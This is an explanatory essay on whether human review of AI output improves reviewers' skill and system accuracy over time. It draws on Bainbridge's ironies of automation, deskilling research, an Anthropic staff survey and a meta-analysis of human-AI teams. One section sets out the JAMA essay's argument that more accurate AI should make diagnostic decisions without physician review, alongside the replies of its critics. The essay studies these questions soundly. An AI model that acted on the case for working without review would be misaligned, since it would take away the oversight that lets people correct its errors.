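# Whether human oversight of AI improves human expertise and system performance over time

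## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks, corrects, approves or stops what an AI system produces or does. For example, doctors check letters drafted by software, and programmers approve code written by AI. Supporters often claim that oversight improves both the reviewers and the system over time, because reviewers learn from the errors they catch and their corrections make the system better. Whether that happens depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as improvement.

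PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a small test of this kind of reviewing by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it. On average, they left two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

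If the same physicians work this way for five years, three things may change. The first is their unaided skill, meaning how well they would answer a patient without a draft. The second is the AI's accuracy, the share of drafts that are right before anyone edits them. The third is the accuracy of the two together, the share of replies that are right when they reach the patient. In the test, 14 of the 18 drafts (78%) were sound before editing. If the physicians added no mistakes of their own, their edits raised that to a little over 15 of 18, about 85%. All of them worked from drafts, so the test did not measure how well they would have replied alone, and a single session cannot show a trend in any of the three.

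The three can also move in different directions. Better drafts could make the replies more accurate while the physicians lose skill. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulates how an organisation might allocate scarce review time. In the simulation, a single review can correct the case at hand, give the reviewer practice, and supply feedback that improves the AI. None of these effects is automatic. A physician who overlooks a fault learns nothing from it unless someone later provides outcome feedback, which means telling the reviewer the correct answer after each case. An edit to one draft improves the next only if someone collects the edit and uses it to change the system.

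### Forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The EU's AI Act, which has a similar aim, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (*Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission). These requirements don't cover whether overseers get better or worse at the underlying task, so a hospital could meet all of them while its doctors' skill declined. Improving both human expertise and system performance would therefore go beyond what the law requires.

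The most useful way to distinguish forms of oversight is by what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person who must approve each output to a gate, and a person who watches and can intervene to a switch. They illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels from an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the second, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Writers usually call the approving person "in the loop" and the watching person "on the loop". The physicians with their drafts were in the loop, since no reply went out until they sent it.

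Auditing happens after decisions have taken effect. A reviewer reads a day's or a week's logs, and any changes the reviewer makes affect only future cases. If the organisation holds decisions back until the review is over, Baum and Laux count that as live oversight with a delay. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will spread as AI systems act with more autonomy, because it scales further than live oversight. However, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who review aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late.

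People also supply feedback for training. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means an annotator who labels the examples a model is least certain about, and who may have no part in live decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to this use, to aviation, and to autonomous weapons. It points out that one person can now fill all the roles, since the user of an AI agent approves its actions, is supposed to prevent harm, and generates data for further training.

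A reviewer overrides the AI by replacing its answer with another. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes two forms: missing a problem because no alert appeared, and dropping a correct judgement because the system gave wrong advice. Under routing, a rule, rather than the reviewer, determines whether the human's or the AI's answer counts in each case.

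Being helped by an AI differs from reviewing one. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who reads a scan with the software's highlights and probability scores on the screen is doing the diagnostic task with help, while a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses is overseeing it. The distinction is less clear when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for a single patient, which Gaube and colleagues count as overseeing in real time. But the mental work differs, because a helped person still has to produce an answer, while a reviewer looks for errors in a finished one. Heydari treats carrying out a task and supervising it as separate capabilities, and allows that delegation may weaken the first while the second develops. Much of the evidence on skill comes from people whom an AI helped, so applying it to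 reviewers requires further argument.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, separate two standards that are easy to run together. Augmentation means that the human-AI team does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Other authors call synergy "complementarity", and Heydari, who calls it "strong complementarity", writes it as

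C = w − max(w_H, w_AI)

Here w is the performance of the team, w_H that of the human alone, and w_AI that of the AI alone. The max is the better of the last two. A positive C means synergy. The measure can be accuracy or something broader that also includes effort or reliability, as long as all three performances are measured the same way under comparable conditions.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The 14-point gain over unaided people is substantial augmentation. But C = 69 − max(55, 73) = −4, so using the AI's answers alone would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern of augmentation without synergy on average across 106 experiments.

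The physicians' test didn't measure w_H, so the formula can't be used to tell whether there was synergy. The team scored about 85 and the drafts alone 78, so review improved on the AI's work. But C would be +7 if the physicians would have got 70% of the replies right on their own, and −10 if they would have got 95% right, in which case the drafts made their work worse.

Augmentation is still the sensible standard in some settings, such as the cases Vaccaro and colleagues mention where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out using the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes weaknesses of synergy as a measure. Researchers can calculate it only after learning the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. It is also purely relative. If a person is right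 40% of the time and an AI is right 45% of the time, they achieve synergy by reaching 50% together, even though they are still wrong half the time. Synergy also leaves out the resources used, so a gain of one point counts even if the review takes twice as long.

A single value of C also describes only one point in time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reviewed all 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as outcome feedback. Scores from such experiments measure how people perform with an AI they have had little chance to get to know.

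### Skill lost, never formed, or learned wrong

Greengrass describes three ways in which working with AI can damage a person's unaided skill, and credits Berzin and Topol (2025) with introducing them together. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person already had, as when an experienced physician who once noticed dangerous drug combinations unprompted no longer does after years of approving AI drafts. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. A trainee who has only ever edited drafts may never learn to notice those combinations. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from AI errors that nobody corrected, as when a physician of any age absorbs a wrong dose from the drafts and then applies it with confidence.

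Greengrass argues that never-skilling can affect senior people as well as beginners. A consultant with thirty years' experience who meets an unusual presentation of a disease for the first time is a novice in that narrow area. If the AI names the disease before the consultant has worked through the alternatives, the consultant may not acquire that knowledge. Clinicians probably ask for the most help with these cases, though Greengrass presents this as a proposition that still needs testing.

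Each task needs its own measure of unaided skill. In colonoscopy, this is usually the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. But a low score on one unaided test doesn't show whether someone lost the skill or never had it. Greengrass suggests measuring how quickly people relearn. Memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so a doctor who improves quickly with some practice probably had the skill before. To test for mis-skilling, researchers expose people to a known AI error and check later, with the AI switched off, whether they repeat it.

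### What to compare the results with

Whether oversight improves performance depends on what one compares it with, and Heydari distinguishes three comparisons that answer different questions.

Synergy compares the team's current performance with that of its better member. An organisation may care more about whether a new workflow beats its current one. Heydari's example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In one arm, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. An early analysis found that the AI arm detected cancer at a similar rate with 44.3% less reading work, and a later one found that it caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. These results are strong evidence for a hospital choosing between the two workflows, but they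 don't establish synergy, which would also require comparable results for the AI alone and the radiologists alone. They also don't show how years of either workflow would affect the radiologists.

That last matter calls for comparing policies over time, with each policy producing its own learning history from the same starting point. Heydari adds up each policy's performance across periods, giving later periods somewhat less weight and subtracting the cost of changing arrangements. An invented example shows why this total can favor a different policy than a single period's results would. Suppose that full reliance on AI yields 90, then 85, then 80, as staff lose skills, while a policy that reserves some cases for unaided practice yields 84, then 86, then 88. Full reliance does better in the first period but worse over all three, by 255 to 258. If each period counts only half as much as the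 one before, full reliance does better overall, by 152.5 to 149. The result therefore depends partly on the weight given to later periods, and Heydari asks researchers to justify that weight and test other values.

Comparisons over time can mislead. In Heydari's example, a person's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 and their unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, while the AI's performance alone stays at 75.

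| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 90 | 85 |
| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Gain over the person alone | 10 | 15 |
| Synergy (C) | 10 | 10 |

The person's results got worse both with the AI and without it, but the gain over the unaided person rose from 10 to 15 because the unaided result fell by 10 points and the assisted result by only 5. Someone who looked only at the gain would conclude that the AI had become more useful and miss the decline. Synergy does not rise in this way, because its benchmark cannot fall below the AI's steady 75. But it doesn't show the decline either, since it is 10 both times even though the assisted result dropped by 5 points.

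Synergy can also fall when performance improves. Suppose the person's corrections improve the AI, as advocates of oversight hope, and raise its own accuracy from 75 to 88, while the person alone stays at 80 and the team moves from 90 to 92. Synergy then falls from 10 to 4, although none of the three scores has dropped. A study of change over time should therefore report the absolute scores, as Heydari recommends, and not only the gap between them.

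Testing someone without AI measures their current unaided skill, but not how skilled they would be if they had worked without AI all along, because they would have practised differently. For example, the unaided score of the person in the table fell from 80 to 70. Without AI, they might have stayed at 80, in which case AI lowered their score by 10 points. They might have improved to 85, in which case AI lowered it by 15. Or a change of job or a run of harder cases might have brought them down to 70 anyway, in which case AI made no difference to their score.

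The problem is worse with learners, because their skills may fall short without ever declining. A trainee's unaided score might rise from 50 to 60 during a year with AI, while similar trainees without it reach 70. Comparing heavy users with light users is not enough to show the effect of AI either. Greengrass notes that harder cases are likely to get more AI support, so heavy users may perform poorly later because of the cases rather than the help.

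As a remedy, Heydari proposes that researchers randomly assign people to different arrangements early on, then compare the groups by testing everyone on the same tasks under the same conditions. The test still slightly affects what it measures, because working without AI is itself practice. Heydari suggests randomly varying how often people take the test, so that researchers can estimate how much of the result comes from the testing.

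## Four answers and where they disagree

People who study or argue about human oversight give four main answers to whether it improves reviewers and AI over time. Some expect reviewers and AI to learn from each other. Others expect reviewers to lose their skill, because the AI now does the work that maintained it. A more radical group thinks reviewers hinder the AI once it is more accurate than they are. A fourth group thinks the outcome depends on how an organisation arranges the work, especially on whether reviewers get the chance to learn. Each answer combines several premises, some of which can be true while others are false.

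### The reviewer and the AI teach each other

Dov Te'eni of Tel Aviv University and colleagues make the main case for this answer, and they call the arrangement reciprocal human-machine learning. Bar-Ilan University's *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning (RHML)* explains that people learn from working with a model, and the model learns from their feedback and oversight. The idea builds on theories from education and psychology about how people learn in pairs.

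Te'eni, Zagalsky, Yahav and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, give two reasons for keeping a person involved. The person can reduce the model's bias and keep its performance from deteriorating, and can also go on learning from what the model finds. Their case has roughly these steps:

1. A reviewer who works with an AI on case after case meets answers that differ from their own.
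2. The two exchange feedback on those cases, so the reviewer finds out where they were wrong and updates what they know.
3. The reviewer's corrections reach the model, which updates too.
4. A better reviewer and a better model take on the next cases, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose dealers on an online forum adopt a new slang word for a drug. A model trained on last year's messages misses it, but an expert reviewing the model's work spots it and relabels the messages. The retrained model then finds other messages with the word, and some of them contain another term the expert had never seen. For this kind of work, Te'eni and colleagues built and tested a system that sorts messages from forums about drug trafficking and hacking.

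In a later paper, *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026), Te'eni and colleagues argue that human control of AI depends on continual human learning. Gila Fruchter, who models the same arrangement mathematically, argues in *Optimizing Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning Decisions* (2025) that because machines keep learning, experts who stop learning will fall further behind until they can no longer meaningfully oversee the machines.

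The 2026 paper also separates two modes of operation. In the stable mode, people oversee the system, which includes routine approval. In the adaptive mode, people and the model learn from each other through an exchange designed for that purpose. This is a narrower claim than the popular one that checking an AI's work makes everyone better.

The weakest step is finding out where the reviewer was wrong. When a model disagrees with an expert, the model may be the one that is mistaken. If the expert defers to it anyway, they learn its error, and if they then label new messages the same way, the model learns the error again. Outcome feedback would guard against this, but the truth about a forum message is often hard to establish, and the best available check may be another expert's opinion.

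The corrections may also never reach the model. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", finds a genuine learning loop only in interactive machine learning, where people's feedback helps the machine improve.

Learning also takes time. Fruchter's model balances the accuracy gained from learning against the effort required, and allows for knowledge to decay. It yields optimal stopping times, after which the gain from further learning no longer justifies the effort. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about control. Unless an organisation also valued its reviewers' ability to oversee, following the model would mean ending their training at that point, even if their understanding of the system then began to fade.

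### Oversight wears away the skill it needs

The classic version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where automatic controls had taken over much of the operators' work. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect. Designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but designers make errors too, and they leave operators with whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

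The argument can be put in five steps:

1. When automation fails, someone has to notice the failure and deal with it.
2. Both of these take skill.
3. People build and keep that skill only by using it and seeing the results.
4. Automation removes most of the occasions for using it.
5. So the better the automation works, the less prepared its overseer is when it fails.

Bainbridge's first example is manual control. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they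 need to be more skilled than average at that moment.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people don't understand or remember much of what they never apply. The operators who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills. Bainbridge was describing what are now called deskilling, the loss of skills people once had, and never-skilling, the failure to acquire them at all.

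An operator who takes over also has to know what the process is doing at that moment. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in without warning has much less information to act on.

Monitoring is hard even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

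Bainbridge also raises a problem that would exist even if operators kept all their skills. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept.

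Bainbridge still expected people to stay involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, and Bainbridge did not follow operators over time to measure how much skill they lost.

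Engineers and researchers at Anthropic have since described something similar. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of them and interviews with 53 about working with the company's AI, Claude. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They checked and guided much of the rest. One person estimated the job had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code.

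Anthropic calls the resulting worry the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade when people use it too much. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely for important work than about being unable to code alone. In the interviews, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind that a talented junior engineer might propose and that only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

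They also suggest how engineers might lose that experience. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude can go straight to the bug, so the engineer misses that learning. People were also stepping in less often. In a sample of 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

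This shows that experienced people found the worry plausible, but nobody tested their skills. The survey was not anonymous, Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and keen users of Claude may have been the most likely to take part. The staff used Claude both to help with their own work and to write code that they reviewed, so their remarks about fading skill don't show which use was responsible.

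The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, extends the argument to office work and law. It describes a cycle in which the AI takes over a task and the person moves into quality assurance, which requires expertise that only doing the task would have maintained. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the intuition for spotting a clause that someone left out on purpose.

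The article adds that AI is improving too fast for overseers to keep up. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The top AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% by 2026. AI overtook the experts on this test, but these figures don't show that the experts got worse, and the article includes no measurements of reviewers' skill over time.

Critics of the erosion argument can most easily attack its claim that automation takes away practice, because reviewing may itself be practice. A programmer who reads AI-written code closely uses much of the knowledge needed to write it. Bainbridge accepts a version of this point, noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. So the loss should depend on how often the AI fails and how much the reviewer thinks between failures. A physician who sees four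 faulty drafts in every 18 has many chances to practise, though the physicians in Biro's test missed most of the faulty drafts.

Some of Anthropic's staff replied instead that they no longer need the skills they are losing. "I just don't need them anymore," one said, adding that the skills could come back if necessary. Others compared the change to earlier ones in programming, when languages began managing memory automatically and people no longer had to do it by hand. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, gives older examples, such as archers displaced by gunpowder and scribes displaced by the printing press.

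These comparisons hold only where nobody needs the old skill to check the new method. An army doesn't need archers to inspect its guns. Programmers can usually trust the software that manages memory, so few check it, although one Anthropic engineer pointed out that most had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. AI-written code is different as long as someone has to review it. If AI becomes reliable enough to need no review, neither the lost skill nor the oversight will matter.

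Supervising may also be a separate skill that grows with practice even as the older skill fades. An editor can become very good at finding weak arguments without writing many essays. One Anthropic employee expected that learning to review AI's work meaningfully would take longer and require more specialisation. If supervising is a separate skill, a test of unaided coding would exaggerate the harm to oversight. A better test would be to plant errors in AI-written code and measure whether experienced reviewers catch more or fewer of them over the years.

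### A more accurate AI does better alone

An essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), draws a much more radical conclusion. It responds to the physician Robert Wachter, who had predicted that physicians working with AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Ezekiel Emanuel is a former White House health policy adviser. A co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

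Their case concerns what they call cognitive medical functions, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment:

1. In these functions AI is already more accurate than physicians, or soon will be.
2. When the AI is more accurate, letting a physician change its answers makes the results worse on average.
3. Patients should get the care that produces the best results.
4. So AI should perform these functions without a physician's review.

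According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the essay predicts that AI able to do this will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The medical reference service epocrates summarizes the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care physicians 37% of the time. As evidence that physicians can lower an AI's performance, the essay cites a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using GPT-4 scored 76%. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

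One explanation for the harm is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to Physicians Practice (2026), about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion is the reverse of automation bias, but a reviewer may have both, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

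A second argument is that good review takes so much time that it cancels out the reason for using AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes this argument about policing. When a narrow tool gives a police officer a single score, the officer can judge whether the score makes sense given context that the tool lacks. A general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself. If it summarises a long case file, for example, the officer can check the summary thoroughly only by reading the file, and then the summary has saved no time. The paper concludes that such tools can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight. This is an argument against the belief that an organisation can have both full productivity and full safety, and an organisation could respond to it just as well by automating less as by relaxing oversight.

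The weakest part of the case for AI alone is its second premise, which assumes that physicians will keep using AI the way they do now. BMJ Future Health (2026), discussing results of this kind, notes that many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system before. The GPT-4 study also tested physicians who were getting help with a diagnosis, so its result is only indirect evidence about physicians who review a finished one. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on its results by overriding it mainly when it is wrong. Whether physicians can learn to recognize those cases is still unknown, and it can't be determined from a low average score.

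Success on test cases also doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement call for caution about the essay's prediction. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the right treatment follows and the patient takes it. Few physicians yet work the way the essay criticises. Among physicians who use AI, only 17% use it to help with diagnoses, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

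Many critics accept that AI may become more accurate but say that physicians serve other purposes too. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports Parsons and Rodman's argument that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions. They say that someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result, and that AI can't do this however accurate it becomes. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees with Emanuel and colleagues that AI will learn to make sense of messy real-world cases. But he thinks they neglect the many things physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, which patients will probably continue to value.

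Accountability is a good reason to have a responsible person, but it doesn't make that person better at finding errors. A physician who signs off on decisions they can't evaluate takes the blame for mistakes they had no real chance of preventing. Accountability is only a formality unless the overseer is competent, so anyone who defends oversight on these grounds also has to answer the argument that oversight makes people less competent over time.

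Unfamiliar cases are another reason to keep a person involved. Bainbridge observed that written procedures can't cover every possibility, and that operators are there to fill the gaps. An AI may likewise do well on common diseases and badly on one that was rare in its training data. But the physician may not have seen the disease either. The physician can then help only by reasoning from a deeper understanding of the body, and that understanding also comes from practice.

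The most technical reply is that a person can catch errors that AI systems share, even if the person is less accurate than they are. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a second, equally accurate AI checks its work. If the two make mistakes independently, the second will be right in about 90 of those 100 cases and can point out the errors. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, it may catch none. A person who gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, but makes mistakes independently of the first AI, will be right in about 80 of those 100 cases.

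However, the same person would also dispute about 180 of the AI's 900 correct answers, and someone would have to work out who was right in each dispute. The benefit also depends on the person judging independently, because a reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may be led into the same mistake.

### It depends on whether people can learn

Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reject the idea that human-AI teams have a fixed level of performance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they argue as follows:

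1. People's judgement improves when they get accurate and timely feedback on a task with useful clues.
2. People working with an AI can use such feedback to learn how reliable they and the AI are on different kinds of cases.
3. Most experiments on human-AI teams have given people no such feedback and little time.
4. So the disappointing average results describe those conditions, and better conditions could produce better teams.

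Berger and colleagues draw on older research into decision-making. People who only read a description of a set of odds often judge them badly, whereas people who experience the same odds through repeated trials come close to what probability theory recommends. Similarly, a reviewer who is told that an AI is 85% accurate doesn't know which cases it gets wrong. After many cases with known answers, the reviewer may notice that the AI does badly on blurred images, for example, and start to check those more carefully.

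Explanations from the AI could help by directing attention to the features that matter, but people need feedback to learn whether to trust the explanations. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Poor performance in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of human bias.

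The fourth step goes beyond the evidence. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, teams did better in the studies that gave feedback, but no study gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others to measure the difference. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

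Workplaces are also worse for learning than laboratories. Berger and colleagues point out that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. A physician may hear about a missed diagnosis months later, or never if the patient went to another hospital. Companies also update their AI systems, and a reviewer who has learned the old version's weaknesses may look for errors in the wrong places.

Learning when to trust an AI is different from learning the task. A reviewer who finds that the AI is nearly always right about one type of scan might stop checking those scans. The team's accuracy could then rise while the reviewer loses the ability to read them alone. Berger and colleagues would count this as a success, since they measure synergy, but Bainbridge would see the start of a problem. So an arrangement that teaches people when to trust the AI could still lead to deskilling unless it also teaches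 them the task.

"It depends on the design" can also become an empty answer. If every failure counts as evidence of bad design, no result could prove the claim wrong. To test it, researchers have to say in advance which features should help and by how much, then try them.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much accountability is worth. Much of it is about facts that researchers can measure.

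The answers disagree most directly about team accuracy. Emanuel and colleagues expect a physician to lower the accuracy of an AI that is already better, whereas Te'eni and colleagues expect both to improve through working together. Comparing the AI alone with the AI and a reviewer can show which is right for a given task today. It can't test the erosion argument, because even if that argument is correct, a team could do very well in its first year using skills that people acquired before the AI arrived.

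Researchers testing that argument have to follow people's skill over several years and measure unaided skill separately from reviewing skill. If both decline, Bainbridge's worry is justified. If only unaided skill declines, the Anthropic staff who no longer miss it may be right, at least until the AI breaks down. Either decline matters little in routine cases to those who want AI to work alone, but it would leave people less able to take over in unfamiliar ones.

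The case for mutual learning depends most on whether reviewers' corrections improve the AI, and that may change as the AI gets better. When reviewers know more than the model, their corrections are good training data. Once the model is usually right, a growing share of their corrections may replace right answers with wrong ones, and training on those would make the model worse.

Every form of oversight depends on sustained attention, but sustaining it is especially hard in mutual learning, because errors become rarer when mutual learning works. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day encounters five errors a day. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer encounters one error every ten working days and has to stay alert through about 500 cases to find it.

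All of these questions depend partly on how the work is designed. Feedback, practice without AI, or a rule that reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer might change how accurate teams are and how much skill people keep. If such changes have large effects, the more pessimistic answers apply to badly designed work, which organisations could fix. If the effects are small or the changes take too much time, organisations will have to decide whether accountability and unfamiliar cases are reason enough to keep a person reviewing an AI that is usually right.

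## Whether human-AI teams beat the better of the two

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. A review of experiments published up to mid-2023 found this pattern, and a later review found it again for generative AI. Results vary widely, and in some recent experiments teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone.

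### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and they described 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tried several arrangements or measured performance in several ways.

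Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted all the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. For synergy, the formula is

g = J × (M_team − M_best) / s

M_team is the team's average score, and M_best is the higher of the average scores for the person alone and the AI alone. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely scores are spread around the average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each of two groups, J is about 0.98. The formula for augmentation uses the average score of people alone in place of M_best.

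Suppose an AI gets 73% of cases right, the human-AI team gets 70% right, and s is 13 points. Then g is about −3/13, or −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same average for synergy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average for augmentation was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or a gain of about 8 points in the same example. The number of points depends on s. If s were 5 points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of about one point.

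The finding that teams do worse on average than their better member is fairly robust. Leaving out any one experiment or paper kept the average effect between −0.28 and −0.19, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured particular results for this comparison. They did find such signs for the comparison with people alone, so the true gain there may be smaller than 0.64.

The average result is a poor guide to any particular team. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, such as differences in tasks, people and AI systems. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. In radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can matter more than all the others, so a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents those errors may be worth having.

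In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles oversight because the person could accept or replace the AI's answer. But most participants were solving a problem with the AI's advice, and few were asked to check finished work.

### Why the relative strength of person and AI matters

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the teams did better on average (g = 0.19), but this estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48), so there may be no real gain. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant. They suggest that creative work combines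 parts that need a person's knowledge with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person had to choose between them.

The results differed even more depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, teams did better than both, by an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone, by an average g of 0.54.

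In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the human-AI team fell short of its better member on one task and beat it on another. In the test with fake hotel reviews, the AI did better than people alone, and the team scored 4 points below the AI. The test with pictures of birds used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

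Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the contrast comes from the benchmark. When the person is stronger, synergy and augmentation both compare the team with the person alone, but when the AI is stronger, the person has to make up the AI's whole lead before any synergy is possible. People gained more from the AI with hotel reviews (14 points) than with birds (9 points), but with hotel reviews they needed 18 points to match the AI alone.

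This matters for oversight because AI systems improve. A reviewer who starts out more accurate than the AI may later be less accurate than it, even if the reviewer's skill never changes. If the pattern across tasks also holds over time, the team could go from outperforming both the reviewer and the AI to doing worse than the AI alone.

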